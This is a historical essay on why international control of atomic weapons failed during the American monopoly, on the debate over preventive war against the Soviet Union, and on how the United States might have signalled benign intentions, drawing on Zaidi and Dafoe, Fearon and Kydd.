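Stalin had a secret bomb project, but a Soviet leader without one would also have had reason to fear inspection. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control often fails because inspection thorough enough to reassure one side exposes the other to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe think this trade-off was especially severe in 1946.

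The Soviet Union's problem with inspection could easily arise between neighbors. A man with a guard dog offers to give it away if he can first make sure the family next door isn't keeping one. He can't see a dog in the cellar by looking over the fence, so he would have to search every room. He would then also learn which windows don't lock, and he would still have his dog when he went home.

An agreement is possible only if some amount of inspection is enough for one side and safe for the other. In 1946 the Americans needed extensive inspection because peaceful and military atomic work looked similar and the Soviet Union was huge and closed to foreigners. The Soviet Union could safely allow very little, because American bomber crews still lacked reliable information about many Soviet targets, including the atomic plants. International inspectors, some of them American, would have found much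 of the information the Strategic Air Command lacked while they were looking for uranium.

Inspectors would also have seen how weak the Soviet Union was. The historian Adam Ulam, whom Wu quotes, thought the Soviet government restricted foreigners so tightly after the war mainly to hide the scale of the damage. If the Americans had known the extent of it, they might have pushed harder.

The Commission's majority tried to make inspection less alarming. Its second report, in September 1947, contained 21 proposals on the rights and limits of inspectors, including when they would need a warrant. The majority still wanted the authority to be able to visit "any accessible place". The Soviet Union offered periodic inspections of plants that governments had declared, but refused to let inspectors live in the country. Such inspections would have been some check on an honest government, but a dishonest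 one would not declare the plant where it was making the bomb. The Soviet proposals almost ignored that possibility.

International ownership did not solve the problem. It would have spared inspectors from guessing what a plant was for, but foreign managers would have run Soviet mines and factories all year round, and someone would still have had to search for secret plants.

The danger to the Soviet Union would have been much smaller if the United States had destroyed its bombs first, since the Americans would then have had much less use for a list of targets. But the Soviet Union had a secret programme, and the Americans would not destroy their bombs until they had searched the country for one.

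### Could any plan have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that international control failed for several reasons, and that removing any one of them would not have saved it. Any order of the stages would have favoured one side. Any inspection system would have been either too weak for the Americans or too intrusive for the Soviet Union. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb. Quarrels over Eastern Europe, Germany and Iran were reducing whatever trust remained from the war.

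Support for the plan in Washington was also weaker than the official offer suggests. Many officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. It could be patient because it expected the monopoly to last. Byrnes had told Baruch that the Russians did not seem to know much about atomic energy, a view based partly on Conant's visit to Moscow, where he had learned nothing about the subject. Even if Stalin had accepted, the treaty would still have needed the consent of Congress, where several members were determined to keep the atomic secret.

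In the best-known Soviet verdict, given forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. He added that Stalin understood very well that Truman would not give up his. People often quote this as proof that the talks were hopeless. It is strong evidence of Stalin's intentions because Gromyko negotiated for him, but Gromyko was speaking long after the event and had an interest in making his own stubbornness look inevitable.

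But Gromyko's remark does not settle why Stalin refused. A more convincing offer might have had some chance if Stalin wanted a bomb because he was sure the Americans would keep theirs, but no offer could have worked if he wanted one whatever they did. Gromyko mentioned both points together and may not have seen any need to separate them.

The case for a missed opportunity rests on how little the Americans tried to reach a deal. They could have dropped the clause on the veto, which American critics thought worthless. They could also have stopped making bombs on the day the uranium survey began, which would have sacrificed little while production was so slow. Stimson had wanted to approach Moscow early and directly, but Washington first settled its position with Britain and Canada, which may have looked to Stalin like a conspiracy. The United States might also have offered to recognise Soviet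 control of Eastern Europe in return for inspectors. The historian Joseph Lieberman, cited by Wu, thought this could have softened the Soviet position. Soviet diplomats did shift a little, on inspection in November 1946 and on majority voting in 1947, but nobody pressed them to find out how much further they would go.

The United States should have tried some of this, if only because it would have learned more from a refusal of generous terms than from a refusal of Baruch's. Even so, a treaty seems unlikely. After his talk with Sobolev, Lindsay considered stopping production and concluded that it would not persuade the Soviet Union to accept inspection. The small Soviet concessions never covered searches for secret plants, and no American government could have given up its bombs without such searches. Stalin had begun his crash programme in August 1945, ten months before he heard Baruch's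 terms. Recognising his control of Eastern Europe would have given him something he largely had already.

A plan probably could have succeeded only in very different circumstances. Zaidi and Dafoe mention Vladislav Zubok's speculation that if Stalin had died in autumn 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. They might have eased the quarrels over Europe, but they would have faced the same American bombs and the same risks from inspection.

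Rough equality between the two countries would have made a bargain easier, because each could have given up the same things at the same time. Later events lend this some support. The two governments did not sign their first agreements to limit strategic weapons until May 1972, and one explanation Wu reports for the delay is that the Soviet Union would not negotiate until it had caught up. By then each side could also count the other's missile silos by satellite, without sending inspectors. The agreements limited the two arsenals rather than abolishing them, so they required much less trust than Baruch's plan.

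In 1946 the Soviet Union was years away from atomic equality with the United States, and could reach it only by building the weapon the plan was meant to forbid. The remaining possibility Zaidi and Dafoe list is that the United States might have stopped the Soviet programme by force or threats, and some Americans were already suggesting this.

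## Who called for preventive war, and why did it not happen?

During the monopoly, a number of American officers and some well-known writers on both sides of the Atlantic argued that the United States should stop the Soviet Union from getting a bomb by threatening or starting a war. Truman never took up the idea. For most of those years he lacked the means to win such a war quickly, his advisers thought the Soviet bomb was further off than it was, and he and many other Americans recoiled from striking first. Any one of these reasons might have been enough to stop him, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

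### The argument for fighting early

The advocates argued that Stalin was hostile and would have atomic bombs within some years. Once both countries had them, they would sooner or later fight a war that ruined the cities of both, whereas a war during the monopoly would ruin only Soviet cities. The advocates concluded that the United States should fight while it alone had the bomb, or threaten war to make Stalin give up his programme.

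The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that war would come "sooner or later". Suppose, using invented figures, that a war in 1947 would have killed ten million people and a war in 1957 a hundred million. Fighting early would save lives on average only if the chance of the later war was above one in ten. The argument will therefore seem overwhelming to someone who thinks the later war is certain, but monstrous to someone who puts the chance at one in twenty.

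The advocates also had to assume that one war would permanently stop the Soviet Union from building atomic weapons. The Harmon committee had no evidence that the planned bombing would destroy much of the Soviet atomic programme. If Soviet scientists had been able to start again afterwards, the United States could still have faced a second war.

A threat seems likely to cause far fewer deaths than an attack. If Stalin would have given way three times out of four, the average death toll from threatening him falls to two and a half million, and the threat is worth making even if the chance of a later war is only one in forty. But if he would always have refused, a sincere threat leads to as many deaths as an attack. Much of the later argument about who advocated preventive war depends on how likely Stalin was to yield, and whether the person making the proposal believed he would.

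### Generals and admirals

General Groves raised the idea of preventive war in a memorandum of January 1946, less than five months after Hiroshima. The memorandum opens the U.S. State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*. Groves wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country make atomic weapons unless that country was a firm ally in which Americans had complete confidence. If any other country started to make them, a realistic United States would destroy its ability to do so before it became a threat.

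Groves was describing what a realistic government would do, and he did not think his own government was realistic. He may also have seen no hurry, since he had told the Senate that the Soviet Union would probably need twenty years to build a bomb. But the Soviet crash programme was already more than four months old when he wrote, so by his own rule the United States should have been preparing to attack.

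Major General Orvil Anderson of the Air Force developed the argument further. In his report on the air war against Japan, quoted in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000), he argued that an enemy commits "an overt act of war" when it builds a force intended for America's eventual destruction. He therefore considered destroying that force before the enemy could use it "defensive action and not aggression". Anderson became commandant of the Air War College in 1947 and often made this argument in lectures to officers.

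Moscow could have used Anderson's definition just as well. The United States was building a bomber force whose war plans targeted Soviet cities, and a Soviet general who had read Anderson could have concluded that the Americans had already committed an act of war. Under such a rule, two countries that arm only because they fear each other are both entitled to strike first.

Other officers published similar views in the Air Force's professional journal. One argued in 1947 for sending bombers on one-way missions and wrote that "the best defense is the first offense in force". In 1948 Colonel Matthew Deichelmann wanted the public "enlightened" about atomic danger, so that its leaders would have the power to act against an enemy preparing to attack. In the Navy, Admiral Ralph Ofstie sent the General Board a memorandum in April 1948 strongly recommending a preventive war fought largely with atomic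 weapons.

The idea came closest to the president through a scientific report on the 1946 Bikini tests. Ofstie had sat on the board that evaluated the tests, under Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In December 1947 the board recommended that the United States revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression" and be ready to attack before a potential enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs before sending the report to the White House, and noted that the decision was political. Forrestal explained in his covering letter that the paragraphs concerned new laws that would redefine aggression and make it the president's duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack.

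Gentile counts this as a proposal for preventive war, but he uses the term broadly. Retaliation against an attack that has not happened yet is closer to pre-emption, since the enemy would at least have to be preparing one. Ofstie also suggested something closer to pre-emption, a surprise attack with biological weapons if there was evidence that the Soviet Union meant to use its own. The line between the two is blurred in practice, because nobody had settled how early in an enemy's preparations a strike would count as pre-emptive, but attacking bombers on the runway is still different from attacking a country that has no bomb.

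American war planners generally assumed that the war would begin with a Soviet advance into Western Europe, and planning how to bomb the Soviet Union was not the same as recommending it. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, confuses the two by citing the war plans Broiler and Trojan as evidence that the Defense Department advocated surprise attacks on the Soviet Union. Gentile, who takes the military interest in preventive war very seriously, finds that such a war never became official policy.

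### Writers and a mathematician

Civilians could speak more boldly than officers because they had no commander to dismiss them. In *The Struggle for the World* (1947), James Burnham, an American philosopher and former Trotskyist, argued that atomic weapons would be safe only under a single power. He thought no world government would come about by consent, so the choice was between a communist empire and an American one. He wanted the United States to keep its monopoly and take the offensive against communism, even at the risk of war, but he set no date for an attack. The military commentator George Fielding Eliot was more specific in *If Russia Strikes* (1949), which called for an ultimatum on atomic control, backed by the threat of American bombing.

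Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, stopped short of either. He told his party's conference in October 1948 that the Western nations were more likely to reach a lasting settlement without bloodshed if they stated their demands before the Soviet Union had the bomb. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper from the Pentagon's files, lists him with Bertrand Russell among those whose reasoning led toward preventive war. That fairly describes his reasoning, but in this speech he hoped that pressure would bring a negotiated settlement.

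The most quoted advocate is John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped found game theory and worked on the bomb at Los Alamos. He supposedly answered people who talked of bombing the Soviet Union tomorrow with "I say why not today?" The quotation comes from an article by Clay Blair in Life magazine in February 1957, a few weeks after von Neumann's death, and later books took it from there. He was fiercely anti-Soviet and may well have talked like this, but a remark reported by a journalist after his death is weak evidence of what he recommended to anyone in government during the monopoly.

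### What did Bertrand Russell propose?

Russell, the British philosopher, had gone to prison for opposing the First World War and later led the campaign against nuclear weapons, so his position in the 1940s has embarrassed admirers and delighted critics. He believed that only a world government with a monopoly of modern weapons could prevent an atomic war, and that the Soviet Union was the main obstacle to one. He had never opposed all wars, and had supported the one against Hitler. The table gives his main statements, which come from Perkins and from the philosopher David Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*

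| Date | Setting | Position | Did he expect Moscow to yield? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Private letter | Only an American war within two years could save the world, but he "should not dream of advocating" it | Does not arise |
| October 1945 | Magazine article | Invite the Soviet Union into a Western-led confederation; if it refuses after time to reflect, war is justified | Thought it possible |
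| Late 1947 | Two speeches | Accept international control or join the alliance, or face war | Yes, probably |
| March 1948 | Magazine article | The same threat | Gave no opinion |
| April 1948 | Magazine article | Best, a division of the world; next best, an early war that America wins | No, he expected war |
| May 1948 | Private letter | War would be worthwhile even at a terrible price | No |
| November 1948 | Talk at Westminster School | Strengthen the West; if Soviet policy does not change, war before the Soviet bomb is better than war after it | Hoped so |

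Russell wrote the letter of May 1948 to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in California. He predicted that a war would leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries" and still thought it worth fighting, because communism "must be wiped out". The full Berlin blockade, which Blitz uses to explain the letter's violent tone, began only in late June. In May Soviet officials were only interfering with traffic to the city, so Russell seems to have reached this opinion without that provocation.

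Russell's talk at Westminster School did him the most harm. Asked what chance Britain would have in another war, he answered that if the present aggressive Soviet policy continued, there were three possibilities: a war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, a far worse war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission and said the choice between the other two seemed clear to him. Newspapers reported that he wanted to attack Russia. Nigel Lawson, who was at the school and later became chancellor of the exchequer, still remembered it that way half a century later. Nicholas Griffin, who edited Russell's letters, replied that Lawson had left out the condition about Soviet policy. Russell had italicized that condition in the printed version.

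Russell denied the reports at once. In a 1951 letter to the New Statesman, he said that at the time of the Baruch Plan he had hoped threats might induce the Soviet Union to accept it. Two years later he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention", while referring readers to that letter. In 1954 Marseille published the letter Russell had sent him. When the BBC interviewer John Freeman asked in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, Russell said that it was "entirely true" and that he did not repent of it, then added that he had not advocated a nuclear war. He later claimed to have forgotten the episode until Marseille reminded him.

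Perkins does not believe Russell had forgotten his old policy entirely, since Russell had described it in print only three years before the letter appeared. He thinks Russell more likely forgot the one letter, was ashamed of it, and passed it off as another example of his milder public position. Blitz, more charitably, thinks the early denials were accurate and that an exasperated Russell later accepted his critics' muddled terms to end the argument.

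Perkins and Blitz also disagree about what to call Russell's policy. Perkins considers it a conditional form of preventive war. Blitz argues that Russell never publicly advocated preventive war, only a conditional threat of war meant to prevent one. He compares Russell to a policeman who warns a suspect that he may face the death penalty unless he confesses. The policeman wants a confession, whereas a prosecutor who asks for the death penalty after the verdict wants an execution. Von Neumann's remark, by contrast, included no condition that Moscow could meet to avoid being bombed.

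Blitz is right that Russell's public proposals gave the Soviet Union a way to avoid war, and reports that he wanted to bomb it immediately were wrong. But the threat meant war if Stalin refused, as Russell acknowledged in 1959: "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called." The April 1948 article also weakens the defence of Russell, because in it he publicly ranked an early American victory second among the possible outcomes and thought the first unlikely.

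Russell's policy would therefore have differed from an attack only if Stalin had yielded, and Russell judged the chances of that poorly. In 1947 George Kennan, the diplomat who proposed containing Soviet expansion by patient resistance, warned that threatening gestures could leave the Kremlin unable to back down, even when it recognised that backing down was sensible. Blitz considers Russell's failure to answer Kennan a weakness. Stalin had refused much smaller demands in London in 1945, partly to avoid looking frightened, and Russell wanted him to open his country to inspectors, or surrender part of its sovereignty, under an explicit threat of atomic war. He might have given in, but more probably the Americans would have had to choose between fighting and admitting that they had been bluffing.

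Albert Einstein agreed with Russell that a world government was needed and disliked the Soviet dictatorship, but he wanted to invite the Soviet Union to join. If it declined, the others would build the organisation without it and let it join later. Russell thought this would merely postpone the problem. He also suggested a more modest fallback in the 1945 article that contained his first public threat. America could keep its bombs for the time being and protect any country that joined an alliance and agreed not to build its own. Perkins points out that this anticipated NATO by four years, and it is much closer to what the Western governments eventually did.

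### The idea after the monopoly

The Soviet test removed part of the case for preventive war but made the rest more urgent, because the Soviet Union would need some years to build a usable arsenal. In April 1950 NSC-68, a secret paper for the National Security Council that argued for massive rearmament, considered a deliberate attack and rejected it, calling the idea "generally unacceptable to Americans". According to the paper, the public would probably support the war once it had begun, but the shock of responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive", and many people would doubt that the government had tried everything else. Foreigners would doubt it more, so the United States would find it difficult to build a satisfactory international order afterwards.

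People often quote NSC 68's rejection of preventive war as a statement of principle, but the paper also gave military reasons. It estimated that atomic bombing alone would not make the Kremlin surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. Even its moral argument assumed that the Soviet army would occupy Western Europe during the war and kill articulate opponents there. The paper still kept open the option of pre-emption, which meant striking the Soviet Union first if a Soviet attack was about to begin.

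Two months later the Korean War began, and in August the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, told an audience at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech. Within a week or so General Anderson told a reporter that, if ordered, he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week, although American intelligence knew little about those sites. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, removed him from the Air War College. Time's *Background For War* observed that Truman had curbed official discussion of preventive war, but that ordinary Americans kept discussing it.

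The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote to Anderson that losing his post had put his view before the country more forcefully than anything else could have. Brodie later judged that preventive war had been a "live issue" among "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans until at least 1950. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), found such thinking more widespread, including inside the government. Both may be right, since many officials could worry aloud about losing the American advantage without being prepared to recommend a war.

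In 1953, the year Dwight Eisenhower succeeded Truman, a committee under James Doolittle, a retired Air Force general, proposed giving the Soviet Union a deadline to come to terms. Gilbert's *Preempt or Prevent* takes this account from the historian Richard Rhodes. Eisenhower was worried too, and in September he wrote privately to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that an endless arms race might drive the United States into war or dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, its leaders would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best moment. Zaidi and Dafoe connect a 1953 discussion of preventive war with Truman, but it probably took place under Eisenhower, because Truman left office that January.

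Eisenhower privately raised the question of preventive war in September 1953. In August 1954 he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed such a war, and at the end of the year he approved a policy paper that ruled it out.

### Why the United States held back

Preventive war faced severe practical obstacles. For most of the monopoly, the United States had few bombs, few aircraft to carry them and poor information about where to aim, and it could not have kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe. The American stockpile was smallest in 1946 and 1947, when the Soviet Union was furthest from a bomb. It had grown a great deal by the middle of 1949, but the Soviet test was then only weeks away. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand bombs, but the Soviet Union had enough to devastate America's European allies. The United States could not have disarmed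 the Soviet Union quickly in any of these years without terrible losses.

Trachtenberg's evidence from the early 1950s supports the view that the United States was cautious in large part because it was weak. He found that officials who considered the country weak in 1950 and 1951 wanted to avoid a confrontation until it had rearmed, and that they became more willing to take risks as its strength grew.

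But the shortage of bombs can only have restrained people who knew about it. The size of the stockpile was a close secret, and Russell, Burnham and Eliot had no way to learn it. They imagined a war that the United States could win quickly, and presumably most of their opponents did too. The public argument about preventive war was therefore largely about whether it would be right. The few officials who knew the figures had a good practical reason to oppose it, but Truman does not seem to have needed that reason. He does not appear to have rejected any worked-out proposal for a preventive war for lack of bombs.

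Overestimating how long the monopoly would last probably mattered less. A government that expected it to last for years had little reason to start a war in 1948, and Truman would have faced a harder decision if he had known that it would end the following summer. But the people who expected the monopoly to end soonest were seldom the ones who wanted a war. Many of the physicists who predicted a Soviet bomb in about five years campaigned for international control, while Groves, who predicted twenty, wrote the memorandum about destroying foreign atomic plants. After the Soviet test exposed the mistake, when the Soviet arsenal was still tiny, NSC-68 considered preventive war and rejected it.

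The remaining explanation is that American leaders opposed preventive war on principle. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", and that the country did not believe in aggression or preventive war. Such claims are easy to make in a memoir, and Gentile thinks that Truman read the deterrence policy of the 1950s back into a period when planners were mainly thinking about how to win. The treatment of Anderson and Matthews is better evidence because it happened at the time, and the government had something to lose by it while it was fighting in Korea and facing hawkish critics at home.

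Americans objected to starting a war far more than to killing civilians in one. The government had plans to bomb seventy Soviet cities, and few people in it seem to have found them as shocking as the idea of striking first. Pearl Harbor had happened less than ten years earlier. Freedman and Michaels (2019), in *Strategy for an Atomic Stalemate*, note that Americans saw atomic bombs as especially suited to aggressors and surprise attacks, and so ill suited to the country's constitutional and military practice. Congress has the power to declare war, and a public debate there would have warned the target. This is presumably why the Bikini board wanted new laws before a president could act.

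American officials also had a credible reason to think war was unnecessary. Kennan argued that the Soviet leaders believed history was on their side and so were "under no ideological compulsion to accomplish its purposes in a hurry". If Stalin was patient rather than reckless like Hitler, a later war was not inevitable, and the argument for an early one lost its main premise. *Historical Trends on Preemption* cites this as one reason preventive war was never seriously considered, but says the most important reason was probably a strong moral aversion to initiating war.

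George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) treats American restraint as a puzzle, since one might expect a country with such a weapon to stop anyone else from acquiring it. The small number of bombs explains much of this restraint, but not all of it. Debate over preventive war continued well after the shortage had ended, and Buhite and Hamel's *War for Peace* (1990) follows it as far as 1955. By then the United States could have done the Soviet Union enormous damage, but it still did not attack. This is some evidence that principle held it back, though the test is imperfect because the Soviet Union could by then retaliate.

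On balance, American military weakness was reason enough not to attack before 1949, but aversion to striking first probably did more to keep the idea from becoming a plan. The evidence cannot show whether that aversion would have lasted if an attack had been easy, because Truman never had that opportunity.

### What a stronger country would have had to overcome

A country with greater means would lose most of these reasons for restraint. If the United States in 1947 had had several hundred deliverable bombs, accurate maps of every Soviet atomic plant and a way to shield Western Europe, the military case against preventive war would have failed. With better intelligence, Truman would also have known how much time he had, although a very large lead can make its holder complacent, as Groves's uranium monopoly did.

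Kennan's argument would have held up better, because it was about the Soviet leaders and did not depend on American strength. The constitutional obstacle would also have remained, unless Congress had passed the laws that the Bikini board wanted.

The moral objection would have been weaker, though still present, if the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union in an afternoon with few deaths. Part of the objection was a refusal to be the aggressor, which did not depend on the size of the arsenal. But much of what NSC-68 warned about, including the shock to the American conscience and the hostility of occupied Europe, came from the scale of the slaughter and the length of the war. A quick attack with few deaths would also have been easier to call defensive, and Anderson had already written the justification. By the earlier arithmetic, if the early war would have killed a hundred thousand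 people instead of ten million, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the later war would have been enough to make the early war look worthwhile.

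## Could the United States have made its good intentions believable?

American restraint did little to reassure Stalin, because he could see that the United States was not attacking him but could not see why. A peaceful country would have held back, and so would an aggressive one that was short of bombs. The United States could probably have given him better evidence of its intentions, but it is much less likely that any evidence would have persuaded him to do without a bomb. He also had to think about future presidents, and some of what well-meaning Americans wanted would have weakened his rule.

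### Bohr's case for telling Moscow early

Niels Bohr saw the problem before the bomb existed. He escaped from occupied Denmark in autumn 1943, and the British told him about the atomic project when he reached England. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) includes long passages from the memoranda he had written for the American government. In the first, dated 3 July 1944, he argued that any temporary advantage from the bomb might matter less than the permanent danger that would follow if countries competed to build it. He wanted the side with the lead to approach its allies before the weapon was finished.

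Bohr proposed opening talks without giving away the bomb's design. In March 1945 he wrote that a first conversation need only cover what each government would do if the physics that everyone knew in outline turned out to work. If that went well, the allies could negotiate a much larger bargain, in which scientists would publish freely and international inspectors could enter every major industrial and military plant. He thought inspection could work because making the explosive materials took such unusual equipment and effort.

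He had two reasons for wanting to move early. He believed that governments could judge one another's sincerity only once they had begun to discuss what each would give up, which is close to what theorists of signalling say now. He also warned that an approach made after one side had got far ahead might look like "an attempt at coercion". In 1944 the United States would have been making an offer to a partner it needed against Germany, but by the time Baruch presented one in 1946, it had destroyed two cities with atomic bombs.

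Bohr put his case to Churchill in May 1944, as Zaidi and Dafoe record, and to Roosevelt on 26 August. *The Thinkability of Nuclear Weapons*, an online essay that draws on the memories of Bohr's son Aage, describes the meeting with Roosevelt as a friendly talk that lasted an hour and a half. Roosevelt seemed taken with the idea and told Bohr not to be discouraged by Churchill, who he said often started from a hard position and came round later.

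Less than a month afterwards, Roosevelt sided with Churchill. In an aide-mémoire written at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), the two men rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb to reach an agreement on its control. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill wanted Britain and the United States to use a joint monopoly to keep the peace after the war. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps toward International Control*, the two governments had promised in August 1943 not to tell any third party about the bomb without each other's consent, so Roosevelt could not have approached Stalin about it against Churchill's wishes without breaking his word to his closest ally.

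Roosevelt did not show the aide-mémoire to his advisers. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) noted on 22 September that the president claimed not to know what was worrying Felix Frankfurter, the Supreme Court justice who had brought him Bohr's memorandum. Three days later, in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush wrote that Roosevelt seemed to have thought the matter "only part way through".

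Bohr was also hard to follow. The passages he published from 1944 never name the Soviet Union. In a talk twenty years later, printed in The New York Review of Books, Oppenheimer remarked how easy it was "for even wise men not to know what Bohr was talking about".

A version of Bohr's first step came up again in June 1945. The Interim Committee, a group of senior officials whom Stimson had gathered to advise on the bomb, recommended telling the Soviet government about the weapon before using it on Japan. It said the president might also suggest later talks on making the weapon "an aid to peace". At Potsdam, Truman mentioned a new weapon but did not suggest talks.

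The silence about the bomb did more harm than Roosevelt or Truman knew, because Stalin had spies in the project and could see that his allies were hiding it from him. Telling him in 1944 would have given away very little and removed one of his reasons for suspicion. If Holloway's later doubts about Bohr's hopes are right, telling him would have achieved little else.

### Stimson's direct approach

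Henry Stimson reached a view similar to Bohr's after changing his mind. At Potsdam in July 1945, he gave Truman a paper advising the United States to go slowly until the Soviet Union protected the liberty of its own citizens. He wanted to explore how the American head start might help bring that about. By September he had decided that it could not, and he told Truman that Soviet leaders would resent any demand for internal change so much that the demand would make an agreement less likely.

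The *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), dated 11 September, sets out his new proposal. After talking to the British, the United States would make the Soviet Union a direct offer to stop developing and making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would also lock away its existing bombs if all three countries promised never to use one in war unless all of them agreed. They might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy. France and China could join later, followed by the United Nations. Stimson insisted that the offer should come from the United States because he thought the Soviet leaders would not take a conference of small countries seriously.

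He admitted that this was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner. But he thought it mattered much less whether the Soviet Union took four years or twenty to build one than whether it was a willing partner by then. He saw a greater risk in continuing to negotiate with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", which would make the Soviet leaders more suspicious and speed up their work.

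The weak point of the memorandum is that Stimson did not mention inspection, so Americans would have had to believe a Soviet promise to stop work on a secret programme. He defended this with a lesson from his long life, that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". That is sometimes true of people, but relying on it with Stalin would have been very risky.

When the Cabinet discussed the plan on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office, it spent most of its time on a different question, whether to share the secret of the bomb. Forrestal called the bomb "the property of the American people". In polls that month, reported in the Department of Energy's history, about 70 per cent of the public and more than 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets. Stimson's successor, Patterson, tried to clear up the confusion. In *Memorandum by the Acting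 Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, he supported the plan and noted that it did not include the methods of making bombs. Acheson, in a memorandum among Truman's papers, also urged cooperation and called secrecy futile and dangerous.

Truman had told Stimson he agreed that the United States should take the Soviet Union into its confidence. But on 3 October he told Congress that he would talk first with Britain and Canada. In November he and Byrnes adopted a plan by Bush that sent the whole subject to the United Nations, which Stimson had warned against. Byrnes liked the plan partly because it let him put off substantive talks with Moscow for a while.

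Byrnes asked Bush and Groves what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime. They answered the next day that the president could announce, at a suitable point in the talks, that the country would make no more bombs. It could store the explosive material in bars for later use in power stations, and international inspectors could check that it stayed there. Bush and Groves thought this would partly prove American good will. Truman never made the announcement, and the United States built seven more bombs in 1946.

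### Why a sincere promise might not be enough

Bohr and Stimson both thought suspicion was the main obstacle and that openness or trust could cure it. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, described the strict form of the commitment problem, an obstacle that remains even when nobody is suspicious. The two states in his model know each other's aims perfectly, those aims never change, and both would prefer to avoid a war. But one is growing stronger. It will be able to demand more next year than it can today, and no court or police force can hold it to a promise not to use that advantage. The other state may decide to fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning.

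Fearon shows that the declining state will attack if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, and c is what a war would cost the declining state. The remaining term, δ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the states care about the next period compared with the present one. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. States that care a great deal about the future may therefore fight an expensive war over a fairly modest shift in power. Fearon adds that the declining state need not expect anyone to attack it. It fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

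In 1945 each country could expect the other to grow stronger, though at different times. The American stockpile would grow first, letting the United States press harder in negotiations. After some years the Soviet Union would have its own bomb and the American advantage would shrink, which worried the advocates of preventive war. Stalin had to worry about the growing American stockpile, but he could do the United States little harm by attacking it. Unlike Fearon's declining state, which has to fight or give way, he could also stop the decline by building a bomb.

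This argument applies even to a benevolent holder with no wish to exploit anyone, because the stronger state in Fearon's model only has to want more of something that the two sides disagree about. Byrnes wanted other parties in the Romanian government, which most Americans would have thought entirely decent. If he had had two hundred bombs behind him, he could have asked for the same in Poland.

Fearon's remedy is for the growing state to hand over some of the sources of its power, if it can do so reliably. Stimson's plan would not have met that test, because the bombs would have stayed in the United States under American control. The international authority proposed in 1946 came closer, since it would have spread its plants among several countries. But the handover itself would have created a new version of the problem. Powell (2006) argues that preventive war and disputes over things that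 affect future bargaining power share the same basic mechanism. Bombs, uranium and the location of secret plants are all such things, which is why the order of the Baruch Plan's stages mattered so much.

### What American restraint could prove

Truman's peaceful speeches could not show that American intentions were good, because a president who wanted to dominate the world would have made the same ones. Fearon proves a similar point about threats. If a state loses nothing by making a statement, it will say whatever gets it the best deal, and its rival learns nothing. He lists several ways for a state to make its words more believable, including building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliances, but these show that it will fight. By joining NATO, the United States could convince Stalin that it would defend Western Europe, but hardly that it was harmless.

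Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) examines how a state can persuade a rival that it is safe to cooperate with. Kydd finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks to cooperate. The signal must also be safe enough for a trustworthy state to be willing to send it.

Kydd relates his result to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Gorbachev had thousands of nuclear warheads, so he could give up a good deal without inviting an invasion. American officials in 1945 had a shrinking army and a handful of bombs, and many sincerely believed similar concessions would be too dangerous. Stalin therefore should not have read too much into the lack of concessions, because a frightened but decent government would have kept making bombs just as a predatory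 one would.

The best signal available was probably the one that Bush and Groves described, which was to stop the bomb factories, done early and without waiting for the talks to go well. A government that meant to rule the world with atomic bombs would hardly have stopped when it had two. The signal would still have been flawed, because the United States could have restarted the factories whenever it liked. Stalin would also have needed to check that they had stopped, so the Americans would have had to let Soviet observers into their most secret plants, which Congress would have hated.

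A rival learns little from seeing that a holder of great power does not attack if the holder is too weak to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival begins by thinking the holder is benign with probability 0.6 and a predator with probability 0.4. Out of 1,000 such holders, 600 would be benign and never attack. If the 400 predators were too weak to win, perhaps 90 per cent of them, or 360, would also hold back. Of the 960 peaceful holders, 600 would be benign, so the rival's probability that the holder is benign would rise only from 0.6 to 0.625.

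Now suppose the predators are strong enough to win easily, so that only 10 per cent of them hold back. The rival then sees 640 peaceful holders, of which 600 are benign, as before, and 40 are predators. The probability that a peaceful holder is benign rises to about 0.94.

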